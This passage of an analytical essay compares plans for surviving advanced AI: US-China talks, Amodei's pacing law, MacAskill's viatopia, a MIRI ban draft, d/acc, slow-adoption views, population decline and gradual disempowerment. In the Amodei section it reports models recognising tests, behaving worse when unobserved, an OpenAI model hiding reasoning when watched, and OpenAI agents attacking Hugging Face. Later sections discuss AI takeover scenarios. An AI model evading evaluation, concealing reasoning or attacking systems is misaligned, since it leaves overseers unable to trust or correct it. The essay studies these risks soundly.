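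The talks with China have gone further than a sceptic might have expected. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations. Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' versions, which match almost word for word except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Trump prefers to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", so the phrase doesn't mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the sense used here.

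The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA notes that none of the written statements from the meeting include the promise. The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

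Kokotajlo compares the co-operation he envisions to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, when hundreds of officials on each side were in constant contact while the two countries kept spying on each other. A few rounds of talks and an alert channel could grow into that. The terms announced so far cover exchanging views, testing and warnings. They don't include counting chips or letting each other's inspectors into data centres, the steps that would let two rivals slow down without trusting each other.

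The two countries are moving apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. Kokotajlo's list of useful early steps includes either enforcing such controls properly or repealing them, so the new limits aren't necessarily a setback for him. But they give China more reason to develop factories that American inspectors have never seen, and the count in Plan A would have to start with those factories.

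## Comparing other accounts of the AI transition

Plan A needs two rival governments to hold back for about ten years, and even Plan A says the world will probably do something else. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to keep building powerful AI, but more slowly. The philosopher William MacAskill looks for a state from which people could still reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Others would not build superintelligence for now. The Foresight Institute has described two versions of 2035, one with AI tools that people can control and one with widely distributed defensive technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change society slowly enough for people to adapt.

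### Building it, but more slowly

Amodei described his end state first, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he hoped for similar gains in mental health, poor countries' economies and peace. He still expected limits, because experiments take time, and people and laws slow things down.

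Amodei addressed the dangers later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asked what a national security adviser should fear if such a country suddenly appeared, and gave five answers.

- The AIs might have hostile goals of their own.
- Terrorists might use them to kill on a huge scale.
- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
- They might put most people out of work and make a few extremely rich.
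- Very fast progress might do harm that nobody foresaw.

Amodei takes a middle position on the first danger. Some people argue that a system trained to achieve many different goals will learn to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei thinks this is too simple. In his account, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. But training also produces a lot of strange, unintended behaviour. If some of it is persistent and destructive, a capable enough system could threaten everyone, whether or not it seeks power. He proposes four defences: training a model's character on a written constitution, studying the computations inside it, monitoring it and publishing its failures, and passing laws that bind careless companies too.

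He wants to look inside the models because testing them has become unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state so that it treated itself as unobserved. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI has since had the same trouble. Its Astra model recognised tests about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model even though the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

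In January Amodei still called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He allowed only for a slight moderation, in which limits on chip sales would hold China back for a few years and democracies could use that lead to build more carefully. By September he had changed his mind about the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI had started to speed up the research that produces better AI, and the OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

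His route has three steps, which don't have to come strictly in order. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace. Third, these governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels for the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

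Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the problems that matter. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, so a year of delay should be worth more now than in 2023.

### How much time the proposals would gain

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models. After training a much more capable model, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic promised to start trying a 14-day version immediately.

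Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, estimates the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In his model, if the legal waiting period started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. The delays are small partly because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

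Even the best of these figures is well short of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to dangerous capabilities, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to twelve weeks.

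Lifland's main objection is that the task is larger than Amodei suggests. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he seems to think that democratic countries could manage most of this by themselves. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowing AI development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to slow down as well.

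Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly alignment research reduces risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each extra year of research halved that chance, it would fall to 5% after two years and below 1% after a little over four. If halving it took five years, it would still be 15% after two years and would take about 22 years to fall below 1%. Five extra months, the top of Lifland's estimate, would reduce it to about 15% at the faster rate and 19% at the slower one. Amodei gives no figure for the rate, and nobody has measured it.

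In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he can find no explanation of why Dario Amodei believes AI can be built safely. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to think the company would notice in time.

Amodei's best reply is that the alternatives are worse. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. If he is right that a long pause isn't possible, the choice is between racing and racing somewhat less, and even a few extra months at the right moment are worth having. That is a good reason to support his law, but it doesn't show that the law would make survival likely.

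Who should control the pace is a separate problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Rodriguez gives a practical reason to doubt that it can. A company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, and OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Amodei largely agrees with both of them, which is why he wants a law. How companies treat his evaluators is a partial test of how far they will go without one. Mowshowitz reports that companies have let the evaluators in but not given them all the access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

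Verification is harder outside the United States. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could tell the difference, but in China only inspectors or monitoring equipment of the kind Plan A describes could do so, and no government has agreed to admit them.

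### Aiming for a good position

Amodei focuses mostly on getting through the transition, while MacAskill is more concerned with where it should lead. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of superintelligence, defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The name means roughly "by way of this place". He compares it to the position of lost hikers, who may not know where they should end up but can see that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

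MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older approaches. The first, utopianism, is to describe a perfect society and try to build it. He thinks its record is terrible, because people in every generation have been confident about the ideal society and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. The second, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to deal with the most urgent problems one at a time, without a grand plan.

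The long reflection, an idea that MacAskill and Ord have promoted, is one possible viatopia. In it, humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes as long as it needs to work out what a good future would be. Viatopia is a wider idea, because another arrangement might put people in an equally good position.

MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls to describe a good position without knowing the destination. Rawls listed things that rational people want whatever their other goals, such as health and freedom of thought. Forethought's provisional list of similar goods for a society includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low levels of catastrophic risk. A viatopia might also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it.

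One item on that list, very low catastrophic risk, is a problem for someone trying to justify an expectation of survival. MacAskill means the list to illustrate viatopia, not to define it, but if that item belongs there, a society that reached viatopia would already have solved most of what the other accounts are trying to solve. The essay leaves the concrete picture for later and names no actors or dates, so the route to viatopia is the least explained part, much as the route to existential security was in Ord's account.

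A follower of Popper would say that people should fix immediate problems and don't need a distant goal. MacAskill replies that superintelligence will bring many enormous problems at once, and that people can't decide which to put first by urgency alone. For example, they could speed AI up to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to become wiser and better at cooperating. Someone who only fixes urgent problems has no way to choose between these, and might take a quick gain that greatly harms later generations. A viatopian can at least compare the options by asking which one keeps more good futures possible.

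In *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in 2025, MacAskill argues that survival is too modest a goal. He calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives by how good the future is if it does. If the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving civilisation achieves on average only 10% of the value it could have had, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible without changing the chance of survival would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

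The 10% is the controversial number. MacAskill defends a figure near it by arguing that a future can lose most of its value by going badly wrong in a single respect. A rich and peaceful civilisation that treated animals or digital minds cruelly might be an example. Someone who thinks most comfortable futures are about equally good would put the figure much higher. At 90%, the gain from survival would be 18 points and the other gain would be 8.

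Either way, these figures are about value, so all three dated claims can still come true if humanity survives but achieves only a tenth of what it could. *Better Futures* gives no reason to expect them to come true, but it does give a reason to ask what kind of world every other route would lead to.

### Not building superintelligence for now

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, drafted an international agreement that shows what such a ban could look like.

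The United States and China would lead it. The main limits would be on training. Nobody could use more than 10^24 computing operations to train a model, and training runs above 10^22 would need monitoring. The higher limit is about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so smaller groups could do little harm quickly. People could keep using existing models.

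The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he considers the kind of system as well as its size, and argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, the generality to do almost any task, and the autonomy to act without people. A system with one or two of these properties can be very useful and still be a tool. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins excels at one task and doesn't act on its own. Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and would cap the speed at which a system runs at about what 100,000 H100s can do. Companies whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness.

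The difference between the caps matters less over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, after ten years a run at MIRI's limit would achieve what a run at Aguirre's limit achieves today. A fixed cap gets weaker as methods improve, so somebody has to keep lowering it or stop the improvement. The MIRI draft therefore bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This would be the hardest part of the ban to enforce, because checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips. Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and requires companies to publish their methods.

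MIRI's researchers believe their agreement would be strong enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it now, but they admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. The steps they explain least are how that will would appear and how the ban would end. The ban might last for decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely, but somebody has to decide when that is. Even with a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the agreement would have only a 55% chance of lasting thirty years. A ban that lasted until 2060 would remove almost all of the risk that superintelligence poses to the 2060 claim, but the indefinite claim would also need either a safe way to end the ban or a ban that never ended.

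Amodei makes the most common objection, that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped, and he can't see how anyone would persuade them not to. Supporters can answer that China would be one of the two leading members under their proposal. Mowshowitz reads Amodei's case against a pause as a case against America stopping alone, and asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's objection about lost benefits is also weaker than it first appears. Rodriguez thinks existing models could transform science and medicine, and no version of the ban would take them away. But the ban would still harm patients whom a more powerful system might have cured.

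Mowshowitz argues by elimination in *Being Against Handoverism*. He writes that, apart from not building superintelligence, every plan he knows for dealing with it either hands control to the AIs, is at least as bad in some other way, or would soon collapse. This puts the burden of proof on anyone with a better plan, but the argument depends on his list being complete. One alternative on the list comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who would use well-aligned AIs to monitor the others and keep people in charge. Barak thinks this fails on the present course because AI is advancing faster than the monitoring. It might work with a cap on the speed of progress, which would make it closer to Amodei's route than to a ban.

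Lifland would combine the approaches. He thinks America should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate either Plan A or the MIRI agreement. If China insisted on racing, America should resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan at least includes a way for a ban to start, but it requires the American government to act first while its president opposes global regulation of AI.

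### Tools, and defences in many hands

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025) describes two worlds in 2035 that avoid superintelligence without centring on a treaty. It presents them as scenarios, not forecasts.

In the first, people have chosen to develop tool AI. Scientists, doctors and officials use powerful specialised systems, and humans still decide what to do with the results. This is close to Aguirre's recommendation, and it also doesn't explain why companies would stop at tools. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that they wouldn't, because a system that can act for itself will usually outperform one that has to wait for a person. An agent can run its own experiments, look up what it needs and correct its mistakes at any hour. Companies already sell agents, which supports his view.

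The best answer is that prices depend partly on laws. An agent that saves a hospital a million dollars a year is a poor investment if the hospital or the developer would have to pay for any harm it causes and no insurer will cover it. Strict liability could make a tool cheaper than an agent. It would deter ordinary companies from using agents much more than it would deter an army, which doesn't buy insurance and may value speed above everything else.

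The second scenario develops an idea that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls d/acc. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive and decentralised, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as secure software, air cleaning and rapid vaccines, and to spread them widely so that nobody controls them all. He thinks easily defended places, like the Swiss mountains, have tended to be freer. A world full of good defences might need less policing and be harder for a would-be dictator to control.

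Amodei supports many of the same defences but doubts they will be enough. Diseases spread by themselves, while detection, vaccines and treatment all need people to organise quickly. Simple measures also go unused, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies supplied an order that contained genetic material from the 1918 flu. The least explained step in this scenario is how defence gets and stays ahead when the same AI helps both sides.

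He also doubts that a large number of AIs would keep each other in check. AI companies use similar training methods, so their systems may share the same faults. Suppose there are ten leading AI systems and each has a 10% chance of being secretly hostile. If their faults are independent, the chance that most of them are hostile is about one in 7,000. If their shared training methods make them either all hostile or all not, the chance is one in ten, the same as for a single system.

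Supporters of decentralisation can answer that this is a reason to make the systems more varied, and that concentration fails in the same way and leaves nobody to resist. Amodei has some sympathy with that, and lists AI companies, including his own, and even democratic governments among those who might misuse a monopoly on powerful AI. But the reply works only for dangers that good systems can contain. A single successful release of a very dangerous disease could do its damage no matter how many other AIs behaved well.

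### If the change is slow anyway

The four approaches so far assume that powerful AI could transform the world within years unless somebody intervenes. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything over several decades while people remained in charge. In a guide published later that year, they stress that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable.

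Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations change the way they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors and retrained the workers. The limits are tighter in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that performed well according to its developer's figures but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals tested it. Failures like that make institutions careful.

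They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system can be brilliant and still control nothing until people give it access to money, machines and authority, and people usually demand evidence of reliability first. They foresee a world where much human work consists of directing and checking AI. They think governments should work toward it by making society more resilient, with better cyber security, more competition and early warning of problems. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because everyone would then depend on a few systems and share their weaknesses.

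If accounts of a gradual AI transition are right, each generation of people gets time to correct the mistakes of the last. That would remove much of the risk that AI poses to the 2060 claim. The least explained part of these accounts is what happens if the early stages speed up so much that careful adoption later no longer protects anyone.

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project made that criticism in 2025. Employees can start using an AI without waiting for their employer to redesign anything, and an AI that does AI research needs no customers. Events in 2026 strengthened the second point. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that AI now helps build its successors. Slow adoption in hospitals and banks did not delay the attack or the use of AI to build new AI.

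Narayanan and Kapoor have a reasonable answer to the attack itself. By Amodei's account, it injured nobody and did very little economic damage, and companies responded as they would to other security failures, by investigating and tightening controls. Many other systems would also have to fail, one after another, before humanity was threatened. Their reply on self-improving AI is more conditional. Late in 2025 they wrote a joint article with Kokotajlo and others who worked on *AI 2027* to find out where they agreed. Both sides accepted that AI will remain a normal technology until it becomes much stronger, and that it would not be normal if developers soon built and deployed a system that could do nearly everything people can. They disagree about whether such a system is coming soon, which is easier to check than a disagreement about how technology works.

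### The six tests

The table treats each approach as an argument for survival, although only some of the authors offered one.

| Test | Slower building | Viatopia | A ban for now | Tools and defences | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated claim, named population | No | No | No | Set in 2035, but no claim | Change over decades, no claim about survival |
| Starting level of risk | Serious, no number | No | High, no number | No | Treats hostile AI as speculative, no number |
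| Reason risk falls and stays low | Better alignment, then AI that helps with defence | Lists low risk as a likely feature, without explaining it | Falls while the ban holds | Tools obey, defences outpace attacks | People keep control as AI spreads |
| Transition account | Good for companies, thin for China | No | Detailed, apart from how it begins and ends | In part | In part |
| Probability | "Good" odds | No | No | No | No |
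| Observations that would count against it | A promise to stop, without named signs | No | Training too cheap to police | No | Very capable systems arriving soon |

The ban has the best-described mechanism, and slower building is closest to what governments and companies are already doing. Neither comes with an estimate of how likely it would be to work if tried, so a reader can't calculate its overall chance of success. Amodei wrote that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, but he doubts that they will.

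### Where the safety would come from

Each approach relies mainly on a different source of safety. A ban relies on delay, while Amodei relies on steering a fast transition, with a little delay to help. The d/acc scenario relies on spreading power so that no single failure is fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the transition already being slow. MacAskill's viatopia could use any of these, as long as people remained free to choose later.

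Some approaches work well together. Delay gives people more time to learn how to steer AI, and clean air or secure software helps however fast AI develops. Other approaches conflict. Spreading powerful AI widely makes it harder to stop or slow later, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A strict ban needs very powerful inspectors, which is what supporters of decentralisation fear. MacAskill's test counts against both extremes, because a published superintelligence and an entrenched inspectorate would each be hard to undo.

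The choice also depends on which mistake would be worse. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and governments impose a ban anyway, people lose decades of medical and economic progress, and a few officials gain powers they may keep. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong and governments rely on adoption being slow, the loss could be permanent. This favours some precautions against fast change, but it doesn't justify every precaution, because a ban that led to a lasting tyranny would also be a permanent loss.

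Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. If researchers learned to reliably detect hidden goals in a model trying to conceal them, Amodei's year or two would look more adequate. If systems from different companies kept failing in the same way, spreading them widely would look less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look stronger if AI kept improving on tests while organisations changed slowly, and weaker if a company automated its own research and progress then sped up sharply. Amodei says that AI can't yet build its successor without human help, but may soon be able to. An agreement like Plan A or the MIRI draft would take years to negotiate and put into effect, so governments that wait for this evidence before starting negotiations may get it too late to use it.

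## Checking that the surviving future is a human one

The accounts of the AI transition mostly concern catastrophes, but people could avoid every catastrophe and still lose the future slowly. They might have too few children to maintain the population, or live under institutions that no longer respond to them. Changed people, digital minds or AI systems might also take over from the human species, and whether that would be a human future depends on what "human" means.

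### How fast the population could shrink

The United Nations projects that world population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100 (*UN projects world population to peak within this century*, 2024). MediaOne's *World Population To Reach 10.3 Billion In 2080s* reports that the UN estimates about an 80% chance of a peak this century. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

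The peak comes from falling fertility, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that the world average is 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, and that more than half of all countries are below 2.1. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can become mothers. The population is still growing because the large generations born when fertility was higher are still having children. But Le Page (2025) reports in *Think of the children* that yearly births peaked in 2012, at 146 million.

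These forecasts may be too high. The UN's population projection for 2100 is already 700 million lower than the one it gave a decade earlier. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts world fertility at 2.2 births per woman in 2025 and finds that China has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. In the UN's low scenario, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7 billion by 2100. Wood Mackenzie did not expect the UN's next revision to be that low.

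In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso expect the population to fall steeply after its peak, and point out that most people already live in countries with fewer than two children for every two adults. They argue that the fall would be bad for the people who remain, because a large population produces more of the ideas that have raised living standards. According to Penguin's summary of the book, humanity's future becomes more fragile and less certain as the population shrinks.

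If the population peaks at 10 billion and fertility then settles at 1.6, roughly the American rate, each generation would be 76% (1.6/2.1) as large as the one before. The table shows how long the fall would take, assuming that a generation takes thirty years, lifespans stay the same and the total shrinks in step with the generations. In reality, the total would lag behind at first.

| Time after the peak | Fertility of 1.9 | Fertility of 1.6 | Fertility of 1.2 |
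|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 9.0 billion | 7.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 90 years | 7.4 billion | 4.4 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 300 years | 3.7 billion | 660 million | 37 million |
| 600 years | 1.4 billion | 43 million | 140,000 |

At a fertility rate of 1.6, the population would take about 250 years to fall to a billion, roughly its size in 1800, and about 1,500 years to fall to 10,000. The population would reach 10,000 only if fertility stayed low in every country and community for fifty generations.

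### Would numbers recover?

Some communities still have large families. North America has about 400,000 Amish people, and their number doubles roughly every twenty years. At that rate, there would be more than 10 billion in about three centuries. This is not a credible forecast, but it shows how quickly a small, growing group could matter in a world with a shrinking population.

For such a group to grow, its members must have enough children and enough of those children must stay. If couples have four children each and half of the children leave, the group only just replaces itself. High fertility can also fall quickly. Women in Quebec, then a devoutly Catholic province, had about four children each in the 1950s and fewer than two by the early 1970s. So one can't count on any particular group to keep growing, though a single group that did so over many centuries would be enough.

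Governments could try to raise birth rates. But according to Particle News' *After the Spike forecasts population peak as global fertility remains below replacement*, which summarises the book's evidence, no country has reversed a sustained fall below replacement, and policies to encourage births have produced only temporary rises. In an extreme example, Romania banned most abortions in 1966. Fertility nearly doubled within a year, from 1.9 to 3.7, then fell again as people found ways around the ban.

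Kazakhstan's fertility rate fell to about 1.8 in the hard years after the Soviet Union collapsed but was above 3 by 2021, so the claim that no country has recovered is too strong if it refers to yearly rates. The claim holds up better for the number of children women have over their whole lives, since a bad decade may only make people postpone having them. Spears and Geruso think one lasting reason for small families is that parents have to give up other things, such as leisure and careers. These alternatives may get more attractive as people get richer, which would explain why modest payments have done so little. A critical reviewer in the Catholic World Report accepts that the decline is a real problem but finds their book less persuasive about its causes and cures.

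Doubling lifespans would only delay population decline. If everybody lived twice as long and had the same number of children, about twice as many people would eventually be alive at once. At a fertility of 1.6, the population halves about every 75 years, so this would offset about 75 years of decline before the fall resumed. A cure for ageing could change this by keeping people alive indefinitely or letting them have children much later. There is no sign of one yet, and nobody has broken the record for the longest verified life, 122 years, since its holder died in 1997.

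None of these reasons guarantees a recovery, but the claims about 2060 and 2126 don't depend on one, because there would be billions of people in both years even in the UN's low scenario. The indefinite claim requires fertility to return to replacement somewhere, and people would have centuries to bring that about before low fertility threatened extinction.

Its indirect effects could come sooner. With fewer researchers, defences might take longer to develop, which would leave people exposed to existing dangers for longer, though new weapons might also arrive more slowly. Wood Mackenzie adds that a shrinking workforce gives companies more reason to replace workers with AI.

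### When institutions stop needing people

Replacing workers could deprive people of influence as well as wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize it. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People influence these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also have to treat people tolerably because they can't run without them.

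A company needs workers, who can strike or leave. A government needs taxes from people's wages, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It also needs soldiers and officials to carry out its orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that machines might have obeyed.

If AI systems do all this work more cheaply, companies and governments can function without people's cooperation. Those that insist on human workers and human decisions fall behind rivals that don't, so even leaders who dislike the change have a reason to go along with it. People may still vote, but a government that doesn't depend on them can more easily ignore or manipulate the result.

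A similar check applies to culture. A movement that persuaded its followers to stop working or eating would soon have no followers. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideas after the human believers were gone, so ideas that harm people could last much longer than they do now.

The three systems also affect one another. As people's share of income shrinks, they have less money to influence politics, and a government that listens to them less has less reason to protect their share. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually be unable to get even what they need to live, in which case disempowerment would lead to extinction.

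Long before that, people could grow richer while losing influence. Suppose people and AI systems each control half of the world's wealth, and the human half grows by 3% a year while the AI half grows by 10%. After fifty years, people would be more than four times richer but would hold less than 4% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their needs. A forecast based on living standards would miss relative disempowerment.

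Oil states offer some evidence, since they too can fund themselves without taxing wages. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have shared much of the oil money through public jobs and subsidies. But neither gives its citizens much say in how they are governed, so the two countries are better evidence that people could lose influence while living comfortably than that they would become destitute. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can last if people build them before the money arrives.

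*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing effective influence with no realistic way of ever getting it back. A temporary loss of influence would not be an existential catastrophe. Elections and parliaments could continue after people were permanently disempowered, so checking whether people are still in control means finding out whether they could reverse an important decision, such as handing the police over to AI, if most of them wanted to.

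### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, starts from the fact that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to their human owners. If they do earn wages, companies can make more AI systems until those wages fall to what the systems cost to run. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. As long as people have the money, they choose which films and ideas sell, even if AI produces all of them.

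*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes making AI agents legally liable, argues that the returns from automation have to go to someone, and that governments could direct them to people who have lost their jobs.

These replies show that people can lose their wages without losing their income, but they are weaker on who would have the income and what would protect it. Most people own little capital, and owning shares helps only while courts and police enforce the owner's rights. A tax can support people with no other power only if the government keeps choosing to collect it for them. *Position* therefore calls on governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to do so.

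The notes agree that ordinary citizens could lose their influence, but not that everyone would. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and if their AI systems were truthful and obedient, they would be warned before they lost power. Such a small group should be able to agree to stop. The notes therefore treat extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, as each about ten times more likely than the disempowerment of all humans by aligned systems. Extreme concentration of power would still leave humans in control, but only a few dozen of them.

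The notes also sketch how everyone might lose out. About twenty AI companies compete, and their customers prefer systems that flatter them to ones that tell them the truth. People become attached to their AIs and come to think it is fine if a growing share of the economy goes to whatever the AIs want. Those who object use AI less and fall behind. This version needs some misalignment but no AI trying to take over, and AI researchers might correct the misalignment before it went that far.

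Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such stories are too calm. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. In the past, people facing disruptive technology have organised, formed coalitions and sometimes changed its course. He expects major conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

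Resistance is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't make the future safe. A violent conflict over AI might be dangerous. Resistance also works best while people still have leverage, and workers can strike against automation only while somebody needs their work. This limits the argument that people can deal with the problem once they see it, because they would understand it better later but might have fewer ways to act.

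### Surviving with little control

Humans might permanently lose control and still live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, argues that this is a likely outcome if AI development continues on its present course. According to the essay, farm animals suffer because people profit from them, whereas a superintelligence would have no use for human labour. We would also pose little threat to it, and keeping us alive would take almost none of its resources. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave us that share and collect all the rest.

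Even if keeping humans alive takes few resources, the AI has to care a little about doing it. The essay suggests that training on human writing might make an AI care that much, and compares this to how people would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if protecting it were safe and took few resources. One commenter answers that a billionaire could spare a stranger a few dollars and usually doesn't. Others reply that people do pay to protect endangered species, and that humanity as a whole would be harder to overlook than one stranger. These are all arguments by analogy, so they suggest that humans could survive under AI control but give no good way to estimate how likely that is.

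On this account, people would lose nearly everything beyond their small allotment. By the essay's count, about four billion galaxies are within reach, and almost all of them would go to the AIs. That could be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, even if all three dated claims came true.

The least resource-intensive way to preserve humanity might not keep anyone alive. In reply to a comment, the essay's author considers a superintelligence that clears the Earth for its own projects and later recreates human society from genetic data and internet archives. The author says this would kill everyone now living but preserve "the future of humanity", which the essay defines as whatever minds and developments originate in modern human civilisation. Those minds need not be biological or ever have been human. Few people told that humanity has a future would take that to include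 this outcome.

### Changed people, digital minds and AI successors

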